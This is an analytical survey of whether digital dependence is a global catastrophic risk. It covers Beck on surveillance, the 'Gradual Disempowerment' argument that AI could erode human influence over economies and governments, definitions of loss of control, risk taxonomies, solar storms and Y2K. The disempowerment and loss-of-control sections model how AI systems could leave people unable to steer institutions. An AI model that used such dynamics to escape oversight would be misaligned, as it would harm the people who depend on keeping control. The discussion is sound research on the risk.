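The rule of impotence is true of most individuals, but that does not mean nobody can control the electricity grid. Several parliaments have closed coal-fired power stations, which an individual could not do alone. Haff's rules show why control over large systems has to be collective, but they do not establish whether groups of people still have that control.

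### A catastrophe that nobody would notice

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies increasingly have to deal with dangers created by their own success. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for American intelligence, revealed that the United States was collecting communications data on a vast scale. In response, Beck's *The Digital Freedom Risk* added the risk in its title to his list of global risks, which already included climate change, nuclear power, financial crises and terrorism.

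People learned to fear nuclear power from accidents such as Chernobyl. They could not learn about the digital freedom risk from an accident, because the catastrophe would be complete global control over information. The people who held such control would have no reason to announce it, so it could happen without anyone else noticing. The world found out about the danger only because control failed, when one man used his access to the system to expose it.

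Beck adds that losing this kind of freedom "does not hurt". A woman whose phone records end up with an intelligence agency does not fall ill, lose her job or have her house flooded, and she may never find out. Beck concludes that awareness of this risk is more fragile than awareness of any other global risk so far.

Beck also thought that the institutions meant to protect her could do their jobs properly and still fail. Article 10 of Germany's constitution protects the privacy of post and telecommunications, and Europe has courts, parliaments and data protection officers to defend such rights. But their powers are mostly national, while the data crosses borders. A German regulator could enforce every rule in Germany and still have no say over what an American agency did with a German's messages. Beck didn't expect governments to solve the problem either. He compared relying on them to asking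 a fox to look after the chickens, because they were working with the digital companies to build the surveillance.

Beck also saw a weakness in this control, since no earlier empire had been so vulnerable to a single person. He told EUROPP, a London School of Economics blog, that he had some hope because people who foresee a catastrophe can act to prevent it. He proposed making data protection a global human right and suggested requiring the big digital companies to accept a professional duty of resistance, so that employees could refuse to take part in abuses. He thought encryption alone would not be enough because it leaves individuals to deal with a global problem.

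Much of Beck's case is about who has control. If an agency can read everyone's messages, citizens have lost control over their information, but the agency's directors may still have plenty, since they could stop the surveillance tomorrow. Haff's technosphere is different because nobody is in a position to direct it.

The argument is also hard to test. If the catastrophe would be invisible, the fact that nobody can see it doesn't count for or against the argument. Snowden's documents were evidence of extensive surveillance, but not of complete control. Complete control would not have to kill anyone, so it might never reach a threshold based on deaths. It could still be an existential risk if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Beck did not try to show that it would be permanent, and his own point that one person can easily expose it suggests that it might not be.

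### When institutions no longer need people

Under Haff's rule of provision, the technosphere must keep most people alive and able to work. The obvious reason is that it needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if artificial intelligence removed that need. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures at present serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
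2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of that work and thinking, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
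5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others more likely. A company can use its wealth to influence the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them. In the extreme case they might not be able to feed or protect themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government that wants to mistreat its citizens today still needs many of them to cooperate. It needs clerks to process its orders, soldiers to carry them out, and workers to earn the wages it taxes. Any of them can refuse, leak documents or go on strike. Most never do, but a sensible ruler takes the possibility into account. If AI systems replaced the clerks and most of the soldiers, and the government raised its money from highly automated companies, it would have much less to fear from ignoring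 an election result, even if citizens kept the vote.

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. Rulers who do not need a productive population have less reason to educate it or listen to it. The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil income, which suggests that strong institutions can survive citizens' loss of this kind of leverage if people build them early enough.

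Competition can be enough to make people lose power, even if nobody wants that outcome and no AI system deceives anyone or seizes anything. If one bank approves loans in a second and another waits for a human to read each application, the slower bank will lose customers. Its directors may value human judgement and still feel they have to give it up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss of control.

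Kulveit and colleagues worry about one-way dependence, in which people still need systems that no longer rely on them. A shop that needs a card company, by contrast, usually has some protection, because the card company also needs shops.

The early steps are easier to accept than the last. Workers would plausibly lose bargaining power if employers stopped needing them. But for people to end up unable to feed themselves, voters, courts, owners and officials would all have to fail to stop the decline over many years. Kulveit and colleagues do not give probabilities for these steps. The version for a machine-learning conference, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, a format for making a case rather than reporting experiments.

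Whether the outcome counts as catastrophic also depends on the definition. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill several million people or severely disrupt the global social and political order. A worldwide loss of political power would qualify even if everyone stayed healthy. Only the last step would qualify under a stricter definition that requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

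### Control over things and the ability to reach one's goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, even though it happens reliably. They think most discussions of AI miss what people care about by treating loss of control as losing control of the AI. For example, a farmer with complete control of his fields will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

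The farmer has control over things without having control in this second sense. The reverse is also possible, since a rail passenger has no control over the train but gets to work every morning. Similarly, British phone companies cannot control GPS but can use it to keep their networks synchronised.

Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control needs. In one of their examples, a manager wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. She must be able to set the target temperature and change it later. She needs a working loop for measuring the temperature, deciding what to do and doing it. The heating must be powerful enough for the coldest day, a requirement they call requisite variety. And the goals of the different parts must not conflict, as they would if an energy-saving program kept turning the heating off.

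This helps show what goes wrong in the older examples. Wiener's factory owner has a broken feedback loop because he does not learn about the unsold bottles. Haff's rule of control is about requisite variety, since a person with few possible responses cannot manage a system with many possible behaviours. The school with the marking software has trouble setting its own goals.

On this view, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. If people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges may be unable to decide cases properly, even though no AI is running the courts. Chin and colleagues think such losses have long existed and do not require anything close to superintelligence.

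People who hold this view say it matters who has lost control, and at what level. A delivery driver whose company starts planning her route by software no longer chooses her turnings. If the parcels arrive on time and she gets home for dinner, she may not have lost anything she cares about. If the software also sets her hours and she cannot get anyone to change them, she has lost control over something more important, even though the company may have gained control over its deliveries. Counting the decisions that people hand to machines therefore does not measure loss of control, because some of the decisions hardly matter.

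The definition is so broad that a bad harvest or an unexpected illness could count as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues also let context determine what is "plausible" and "reliable", so two people could agree on all the facts about the driver and still disagree about whether she is in control. For questions about digital systems, it is safer to ask separately whether people can steer or stop a system and whether they can get what they need.

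### When delegation becomes loss

The best objection to the arguments above is that people have always let others decide things for them, and handing work to machines is no different. A patient lets a surgeon choose where to cut, and a saver lets a bank choose whom to lend to. Neither has lost control in any worrying sense, because the patient can get a second opinion and the saver can move her money. Likewise, people can take back the control they delegate to a machine as long as they can correct the system or stop using it.

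Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that their feedback loops all run in one direction, with each loss of influence leading to another, whereas real societies push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He therefore thinks a uniform, permanent loss of power worldwide is unlikely.

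This is a serious problem for any account in which people gradually lose power without a fight, but Jedlička's examples offer limited reassurance. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood strike won limits on the use of AI, but strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People would have the most power to resist early on, when the danger was still hard to see. Jedlička also thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from the technology.

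The main reply to the objection is that leaving can become more expensive even while the right to leave remains. Consider a shop that sells £1,000 of goods a day and keeps £200 after paying its suppliers. All its customers pay by card, and the card company charges 2 per cent, or £20 a day. At first, customers who have no other way to pay account for only 5 per cent of sales. If the shop stopped taking cards, it would lose £50 of sales a day, which earn it £10, but save the £20 charge. It would be £10 a day better off.

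Now suppose that half the customers get so used to cards that they stop carrying cash. If the shop stopped taking cards, it would lose £500 of sales a day, which are worth £100 to it. The card company could therefore raise its charge to almost 10 per cent before the shop would do better to leave. These figures are invented, but they show how the shopkeeper can lose most of her power to refuse while the system works and her legal rights stay the same. Her customers caused this without meaning to, by leaving their cash at home.

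Kulveit and colleagues argue that network effects can leave people with no workable way to opt out. Competition makes opting out harder, because a company that goes back to slower human decisions may lose business to one that does not. It also becomes harder as old equipment and the people who know how to use it disappear. Winner's concept of technological drift describes this process over decades.

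The shop example also shows that the reply leaves out ways to make leaving cheaper. Leaving is expensive for one shop, but it might be much cheaper if everyone left together, since customers would start carrying cash again. A government can also lower the cost without anyone having to leave, by requiring shops to accept cash or banks to support offline payments. Jedlička uses railways as an example of lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Yet the United States had more than 20 incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and its railways later settled on a standard one despite the cost of changing.

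Delegation becomes loss of control when people cannot take a task back without more harm or disruption than they can bear. It also becomes loss of control when they cannot tell that something is wrong, because then, like Beck's phone user, they have no reason to try. By this test, much of today's digital dependence is still delegation, though some of it is becoming hard to reverse. The argument about the difficulty of leaving shows how delegation could turn into loss of control, but not that it must, because people who are losing their power to leave can sometimes act together to restore it.

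### Why better reliability is not always the answer

People who fear breakdown want more reliable systems, but those who fear loss of control think greater reliability can make matters worse. If card payments fail for a day every year, a sensible shopkeeper keeps a cash drawer and makes sure her staff can use it. If they work without fail for ten years, she may get rid of the drawer and hire people who have never given change. Greater reliability makes failures less likely, but it also makes it more expensive to stop using the system. People may also lose the skills they need to do without it, since skills tend to fade without practice.

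Faults in a system bring in engineers, regulators and angry customers, who may then ask whether it is doing what they want. A perfectly reliable system would take away that prompt to question it. If the Mending Apparatus in Forster's underground city had worked, the beds would have kept appearing and people might have gone on living in their cells indefinitely, which someone who fears breakdown would see as a success.

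Some measures help against both dangers, while others involve a choice:

| Measure | Effect on breakdown | Effect on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More backup power for data centres | Makes it less likely | Does not help, and may encourage people to rely on the centres more |
| A fallback that people can really use | Limits the harm | Helps, because people can refuse to use the main system |
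| Automatic repairs that need no human approval | Usually makes it less likely | Can make it worse if nobody is able to intervene |
| Protection for employees who report abuses | Helps if they also report faults | Helps people find out what a system is being used for |

Letwin's walkie-talkies do well in this comparison. He wanted them for emergencies, but an ambulance service that can work without its digital network can also more easily reject a bad contract for it.

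Automatic repair is the hardest case. Protective equipment on a power grid has to disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, so requiring a person to approve each disconnection would cause blackouts. Engineers can still let people choose the settings in advance, review what the equipment did and change it afterwards. This preserves control over the grid, but only if the people reviewing the settings understand them well enough to know when they are wrong.

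## The view that dependence is a weakness running through other risks, not a category

UNDRR and the writers on loss of control disagree about what might go wrong, but both see the danger in the technology and how people use it. Many scholars of global catastrophe instead think dependence makes other dangers worse. A power company that can run its grid only by remote control will cope less well with a war, a flood or a pandemic than one whose engineers can work the switches by hand. On this view, dependence should not be listed beside war and pandemics as a separate category of risk.

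### Why many lists leave it out

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed six threats for the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. A pandemic or a nuclear war could kill people who had never owned a computer. Digital dependence kills people only if something goes wrong with the systems they rely on, and the cause is often already on lists of global risks.

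Some lists do include digital failure. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. Their briefing, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, which UNDRR published three years before its report on digital systems, lists the ten hazards on which the 254 responses showed most agreement. These include infrastructure disruption and hazards from the "internet of things" (everyday objects and machines connected to the internet), as well as pandemics, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict.

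The survey measured how far experts agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how likely or deadly the hazard is. All 26 people who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could escalate, whereas opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so a few like-minded specialists could have put one in the top ten. Some experts do take digital failure seriously as a hazard, but the survey does not settle whether they should classify it as one.

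### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; a reprint of a 2018 paper) breaks each catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reason people do not prevent or limit it. In an asteroid impact, for example, food production fails for lack of sunlight, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

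A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in levels. The lower levels include the physical environment and the cells and organs of the human body, which people need to stay alive. The higher levels include food supply, health care and utilities, which help keep the population at its present size. One family can live without an electricity grid, but it is much less clear that eight billion people could.

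Failures can spread in three ways, which may also combine:

- Natural processes can carry them, as when winds spread volcanic dust.
- Replicators, such as viruses and computer worms, make copies of themselves.
- Human networks, such as air routes and the internet, carry people, goods and information.

Digital systems therefore appear twice in this scheme, as things that can fail and as routes by which other failures spread. Avin and colleagues describe a cyberattack that shuts down health and security systems and then disrupts mines and power plants.

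The lack of a fallback belongs in the third part, among the failures of prevention and mitigation. These failures can be individual, interpersonal, institutional or beyond any one institution. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, one failure was institutional, because the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the scheme with eight scenarios, from asteroid impact to weaponised AI, none of which is an accidental digital failure. But their six examples of ways to reduce risk include "digital resilience", alongside nuclear disarmament and growing food without sunlight. They say the eight scenarios are far from a complete list, so the omission doesn't show that they ruled out digital failure as a catastrophe. Still, the two lists together illustrate the weakness view well, because they include protection against digital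 failure as a way to reduce risk without listing the failure itself as a catastrophe.

They also caution that a measure does not deserve priority just because it helps against several risks. Its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter, and supporters of digital resilience should take these into account.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk concentrates on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. They use a formula from disaster studies:

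Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us", while a vulnerability is the way people die of it. The two meet through exposure.

The formula has no units, so it cannot be used to calculate a death toll. But because it multiplies its terms, it implies that halving a vulnerability would halve the risk from every hazard that works through it, including hazards nobody has thought of, whereas halving one hazard would leave the others as dangerous as before.

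Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of vulnerability by how people come to have them:

- **Ontological** vulnerability comes with being human. People need food, water and air, whatever their technology.
- **Passive** vulnerability comes from failing to act. Humanity has no working defence against asteroids, for instance.
- **Active** vulnerability comes from what people have built or organised without enough care. One example is a security flaw in a computer chip that almost everyone uses.
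- **Intentional** vulnerability is there because somebody wants it. An intelligence service may know about a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and keep quiet, so that it can use the flaw against a rival.

They match the last three to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. The distinction matters because each may need a different remedy. Suppose three water companies cannot run their pumps without an internet connection. One never thought about this dependence, one removed its manual controls to save money, and one has a hidden remote connection that a security agency asked it to keep. Losing the connection would stop the pumps at all three. But the first company may need only advice, the second probably needs a regulator, and the third cannot fix the problem until the agency changes its mind.

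Liu and colleagues classify centralised, uniform electricity grids, which a solar flare could disable, as an active vulnerability. They classify the internet and energy markets as exposure, because these create new places where hazards and vulnerabilities can meet. A hospital without paper records is vulnerable, and its link to a data centre 500 miles away exposes it to floods there. Its dependence on the data centre seems to involve both vulnerability and exposure, so it is unclear why grids and the internet belong in different categories.

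Their most ambitious claim is that, if vulnerability is extreme enough, a minor event could start a chain of failures that ends in collapse. This is the "boring apocalypse" of the title, and it resembles Manheim's fragile world. They cite historians who describe civilisations falling quickly after small shocks. That makes the idea worth taking seriously, but the fall of ancient states is weak evidence of how electronic networks fail or how fast engineers can restore them.

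### Risk that comes from the way the world works

Arnscheidt and colleagues ask where hazards and vulnerabilities come from. Asteroids come from outside society, but ordinary political and economic activity produces nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, and it produces vulnerabilities too. A company that closes its spare warehouse saves money this year, but most of the people who would suffer in a shortage work elsewhere. Thousands of such decisions can make the world more fragile without anyone intending it.

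They identify three trends that increase vulnerability. The world has become more interconnected and less diverse, and people increasingly rely on technology and organisations that no individual fully understands. They illustrate interconnection with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Similarly, imports can make up for a bad local harvest, but the same trade links can spread a much larger failure.

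Two other terms in the framework, vulnerability and amplification, help in analysing digital dependence. Vulnerability exists before a hazard strikes, and amplification is the process by which the hazard then does far more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

Latent risk is risk that stays inactive until conditions change. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might work for decades, but if people suddenly had to stop, the planet would warm rapidly. A shop that has thrown out its cash drawer carries the same sort of risk while its card terminal works. On a global scale, Arnscheidt and colleagues worry most about the aftermath of a collapse. Survivors who had lost advanced technology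 might be unable to rebuild it, because earlier generations have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels.

Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that humanity faces a single global catastrophic risk with many contributors, rather than a set of separate risks. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether digital dependence is a risk of its own, but the same is true of many items on standard lists of global risks. For example, most deaths in a nuclear war might come from starvation after smoke had cooled the planet, so they would depend on how people grow and trade food. The objection that digital dependence does harm only in combination with other things therefore casts doubt on the standard lists too.

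### A taxonomy that starts from digital technology

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risks* (2025) is devoted to digital risk, but dependence is not one of its six classes, which are Financial, Geopolitical, Technology, Environmental, Social and Governance. The classes are divided into families and then individual types of risk, grouped by similarity of cause. The taxonomy reports 36 families and 139 types, although its tables define only about 90 types.

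None of the families is called dependence. It turns up in several places instead:

| Class | Family | How dependence appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Critical Infrastructure | Reliance on digital systems makes essential services a target for cyberattacks |
| Technology | Industrial Accident | People who rely on automatic monitoring may miss small errors that grow into large ones |
| Environmental | Food Security | A failure of automated production or transport could cause food shortages |
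| Social | Health Trends | Medical staff may rely too much on digital records and tools |

This gives the weakness view some support, because researchers who set out to classify digital risks ended up spreading dependence across half of their classes. But they took the classes and nearly all the families from the centre's 2019 taxonomy of business risks, so dependence was unlikely to get a family of its own. That taxonomy also mostly covers risks to companies and economies, such as lower wages, higher tariffs and loss of trust in a brand. It was not designed to identify events that could kill a tenth of humanity.

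### One solar storm in four schemes

Suppose a severe solar storm brings down several electricity grids and damages satellites. Phone networks fail when their batteries run out. An ambulance dispatcher cannot locate a caller, a hospital cannot open the records of the patient who does arrive, and some people die who would have lived on an ordinary day. The four schemes would divide up these events as follows:

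| Scheme | Where the storm goes | Where dependence goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avin and colleagues | The initial threat, which can reach much of the world by natural means | Electricity and health care as critical systems, networks as a way for failures to spread, and missing fallbacks as a failure of mitigation |
| Liu and colleagues | A hazard that people face simply by living on Earth | Centralised grids as an active vulnerability, and shared networks as an exposure |
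| Arnscheidt and colleagues | A hazard from outside the global system | Latent risk and vulnerability before the storm, and amplification as the failures spread |
| Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies | No obvious place | Mainly Critical Infrastructure, with further effects under Food Security and Health Trends |

The storm has no obvious place in the Cambridge taxonomy because the researchers removed a family called "Space" when they adapted the older scheme. But the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2020* (2021) listed solar storms as a separate threat, alongside pandemics and wars between states. The same institution can treat an event as a main threat in one scheme and nearly leave it out of another, depending on what each scheme is for.

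Dependence matters in all four schemes but is not a main heading in any of them. One reason is that dependence is already part of how existing hazards are defined. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021) defines space weather as solar or space phenomena that can harm technology. Space weather is a hazard largely because people depend on electrical equipment. A storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 would probably have had little effect a century earlier beyond producing auroras.

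There is also a practical argument for classifying the whole disaster as a solar storm risk. Hapgood (2020), in *Summary of Space Weather worst case environments*, points out that many space weather risks will arrive close together because they share an origin on the Sun. A planner who prepared separately for the loss of satellites and the loss of the grid might rely on each as a backup for the other. Someone responsible for solar storms would be more likely to see that both could fail in the same week. However, she would have no particular reason to notice that a flood or a faulty update could stop the same ambulance service that a storm could.

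### Its own causes, remedies and harms

We can test whether a risk deserves its own category by asking whether it has its own causes, its own remedies, and harms not already counted under another heading. Pandemics do well on all three, since they come from pathogens, call for vaccines and quarantine, and kill people through disease.

Whether the category has its own causes depends on whether it covers digital failure or digital dependence. Many digital failures begin with a storm, a heatwave or an attack, which already have their own categories. But a faulty software update can stop services without any of these, as the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 showed, so digital failure has some causes of its own. Digital dependence is a condition rather than an event. Its causes, such as cost-cutting and the loss of old skills, work over decades and never produce a disaster by themselves.

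Digital dependence has a stronger claim to being a category when judged by its remedies. A solar forecast doesn't help with a faulty software update, and a flood wall doesn't help with a faulty update or a solar storm. A printed list of each patient's medicines would help in all three cases, as would an independent clock for a phone network or a card terminal that can approve payments offline. Designing these measures takes different expertise from studying the Sun or rivers.

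The third question is the hardest for supporters of a separate category. If a storm stops the ambulances or an army cuts the cables, the resulting deaths are already counted under storms or war. That leaves only failures that begin inside the digital systems for the new category. These are real, but they are a small part of what UNDRR and its partners have in mind. Of their three detailed scenarios, one begins with a storm and another with a volcanic eruption.

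Applying the third question strictly would also remove some categories that people find useful. One of the ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues selected is antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them. It is as much a weakness in medicine's defences as a hazard, because it kills only through infections, and a doctor could record every death under the infection. Yet resistance has its own remedies, such as more careful use of antibiotics, and researchers associated it with an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019. Recording those deaths only under conditions such as pneumonia and sepsis would hide their link to resistance.

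The comparison with antibiotic resistance is the best answer to people who think a weakness can never be a category. But researchers can test bacteria for resistance and estimate how many deaths it contributes to, while nobody has produced a comparable worldwide figure to support treating digital dependence as a category.

The test gives a different result for loss of control. If people gradually lost political power to automated institutions that worked perfectly, no storm, war or equipment failure would account for the harm. A government could file this loss of power under AI, which is on RAND's list, but could not treat it merely as something that makes other disasters worse. The weakness view is therefore a much better reply to fears of breakdown than to fears of losing control.

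### No owner without a name

Supporters of a separate category can reply that what dependence is matters less than who will deal with it. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that systemic risks often have no identifiable owner. Liu and colleagues count the lack of a widely shared vocabulary for existential vulnerabilities as a vulnerability in itself.

One problem with dividing responsibility for dependence among other risks is that no official counts the full benefit of a measure that reduces several of them. Suppose that paper backups for a country's hospital records would cost £10 million and prevent an expected £4 million of harm from solar storms, £4 million from floods and £4 million from faulty software. The officials responsible for storms, floods and software would each correctly calculate that the cost exceeds the benefit for their own risk, and reject the proposal. The country would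 miss a chance to prevent £12 million of expected harm for £10 million. An official responsible for digital dependence would add up the benefits and approve the backups.

Sceptics about the category can accept all this and still object that a new name makes double counting more likely. In an invented example, a government estimates that over ten years digital failures will contribute to 80 deaths from solar storms, 30 from floods and 90 from war. It expects another 10 deaths from software faults that have no outside cause.

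| Entry in the register | Hazards only | Digital failure added on top | Shared deaths moved to digital failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar storm | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Flood | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| War | 1,000 | 1,000 | 910 |
| Digital failure | No entry | 210 | 210 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,510 | 1,310 |

The correct total is 1,310. The first version omits the 10 deaths from software faults, which is an argument for a new entry. The second version counts 200 deaths twice. The third has the correct total, but moving 80 deaths out of the solar storm entry makes solar storms look like a minor problem. The government might then cut the forecasting that would have prevented some of those deaths.

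There is no single correct way to divide those 80 deaths between the storm and the dependence, because both were necessary to cause them. Preventing either would save the same people. The official for storms and the official for digital failure could therefore each truthfully claim that her budget might save 80 lives, and a finance minister who adds the two figures might mistakenly expect to save 160.

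The 302-hazard catalogue already has this sort of overlap. It lists space weather under extraterrestrial hazards, as does the disaster database EM-DAT's *Extra-terrestrial Hazards*. Stauffer and colleagues also mention solar flares as a cause of infrastructure disruption and space weather as a danger to the internet of things, so one storm could count under three headings. This is harmless there because they were not adding up deaths, but it would matter to anyone using the list to divide a budget.

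Double counting is a good reason to leave digital dependence out of a sum of expected deaths, but a much weaker reason to leave no one responsible for it. A government can assign responsibility for a weakness without estimating how many deaths it would cause. Arnscheidt and colleagues propose central risk offices that would take responsibility for catastrophic risk, monitor what contributes to it and plan responses. Such an office could ask every department how its emergency plans would work without phones, satellite time or electronic records, and publish the answers. It would also need some power over the departments' budgets. Otherwise, the official responsible for storms could agree that hospitals need paper backups and still decline to pay for them.

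## The view that digital failures are serious but stay below global catastrophe

Sceptics doubt that a digital failure would last long enough, or that people would cope badly enough, for it to become a global catastrophe.

### The test of a global shock

In *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, Sommer and Brown (2011) asked whether a digital failure or attack could be as devastating as a large pandemic or the banking crisis that began in 2007. They wrote it for an OECD project on "future global shocks", meaning events that spread across borders and are too big for countries to handle separately.

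This test depends on an event's effects across countries rather than its death toll. The banking crisis passed, but the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 failed because its effects outside Haiti were small. A global shock can therefore be far smaller than a global catastrophe. If few digital failures could cause a global shock, even fewer could cause a global catastrophe.

Sommer and Brown worked through a series of possible failures and considered what might trigger each one, how far it would spread and how long recovery would take. These are some of their judgements:

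| Event | Likely recovery | Could it cause a global shock? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious flaw in a popular operating system | First advice in one or two days, full fix in a week or more | Unlikely |
| Software failure at a large telecoms company | Perhaps a few hours | Unlikely |
| Large power failure | Hours in most places, days in remote ones | Unlikely |
| Physical damage to the systems that settle payments between banks | Hours, unless the backup site fails too | Only briefly |
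| Attack on a basic flaw in the internet's infrastructure | Depends on how soon engineers agree on a remedy | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Very large solar storm | Several months if satellites need replacing | Yes |

They had several reasons for expecting most failures to stay small. Networks can usually route internet traffic around a broken link. Most digital failures damage software or data and leave the equipment intact, so engineers can often reload an earlier version. If one bank stops working, a rival can take over some of its business. The networks that carry the most important financial data are also separate from the public internet.

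Sommer and Brown made exceptions for a solar storm and a flaw in the internet's basic protocols. They also worried about combinations, such as two digital failures at once or one during a pandemic. They expected the worst disasters to begin outside digital systems and become harder to manage when overloaded networks crashed. On these points their study, the sceptics' main one, matches UNDRR's view.

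An obvious objection is that digital dependence has grown since 2011, as Sommer and Brown expected. They warned that organisations would close local offices and shed staff as they moved services online, so that "if the web-based service fails, there is no fall back". They also feared that large cloud computing centres could become single points of failure. Switching to a rival bank helps little if both banks use the same cloud company. The worldwide IT outage of July 2024 showed that one supplier's faulty update can stop many unconnected organisations on the same day.

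Greater dependence makes each hour of an outage more harmful, but it doesn't necessarily make the outage longer, because engineers can still reload an earlier version of the software. The 2011 conclusion is therefore weaker now, but nobody has shown it to be wrong. According to a later paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the size of systemic cyber risk is still unknown.

### What people do when systems fail

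In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) assumes for the sake of argument that an attack could disrupt or destroy infrastructure on a huge scale, and asks whether society would then collapse. Because he focuses on what happens after the systems stop, most of his argument applies equally to accidents.

Military planners made a similar prediction in the 1920s. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart thought a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden blow from the air could paralyse it. Bombing destroyed more cities in the Second World War than in any previous war, yet Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation. In Hiroshima, survivors began searching for the injured within minutes of the explosion. Within a day they had restored power to some areas, and staff from 12 banks had gathered in one building and begun making payments.

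After the Second World War, the American military paid for research on disasters because it feared that civilians would panic under atomic attack. The researchers found that group panic is rare and that survivors usually do much of the first rescue work. During the North American blackout of August 2003, New Yorkers began directing traffic at junctions within minutes. Lawson puts the economic cost of the blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion and says that few if any people died, although one report attributed as many as 11 deaths to it. He says it lasted two days, longer than Sommer and Brown thought any power cut on that scale had lasted.

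Lawson infers that a digital attack is unlikely to make societies collapse, since bombing whole cities did not. In *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, Lawson (2020) writes that no cyberattack had yet come close to the catastrophes people had predicted for more than two decades.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects mass panic, but the danger in UNDRR's solar storm scenario is that transformers are slow to replace, however sensibly people behave. People can direct traffic without electricity, but other services need it. In the same blackout, water supplies failed in places because the pumps had no power, and neighbours could share only the bottled water they already had. Mobile phone services were also disrupted when backup generators ran out of fuel.

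People need the right skills and supplies to improvise. The Hiroshima bank clerks already knew how to make payments without a computer, but a modern branch might have neither the cash nor anyone who knew how to keep a paper ledger. Past recoveries also happened while most systems elsewhere still worked. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people, but most of the United States and Canada still had power and could have sent fuel, food and engineers if the blackout had lasted longer. A failure on several continents would leave fewer people able to help.

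Lawson accepts part of this. He says communities with weak social ties, poor local government or economic hardship cope worse with disasters, so he wants governments to strengthen them beforehand. He also recommends better maintenance and more local electricity generation. Letwin is far more worried, but he could support all of these measures.

People who predict digital collapse risk repeating the airpower theorists' mistake. When New York coped with several blackouts in the 1930s, the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. People can protect any theory of collapse this way, by explaining away every failure that ends well. But sceptics should also accept the theorists' valid point that a system's survival so far does not prove it cannot fail.

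### The millennium bug

For decades, programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. On 1 January 2000, a computer might read 00 as 1900 and reject a valid bank card as a century out of date. The problem became known as the millennium bug, or Y2K. Thomas (2017) points out in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that software errors were familiar, but this one could make a great many systems fail at the same time, which made it a possible common-cause failure on a global scale.

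Governments and companies spent heavily on finding and fixing the fault. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an official estimate of $100 billion for the United States. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from about $320 billion to $500 billion.

Hundreds of things still went wrong, but the committee found no serious disruption. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January. Dialysis machines failed in Egypt, and a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat. The committee could not confirm that the date change caused every problem on its list. It also thought that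 many faults never became public because companies just fixed them.

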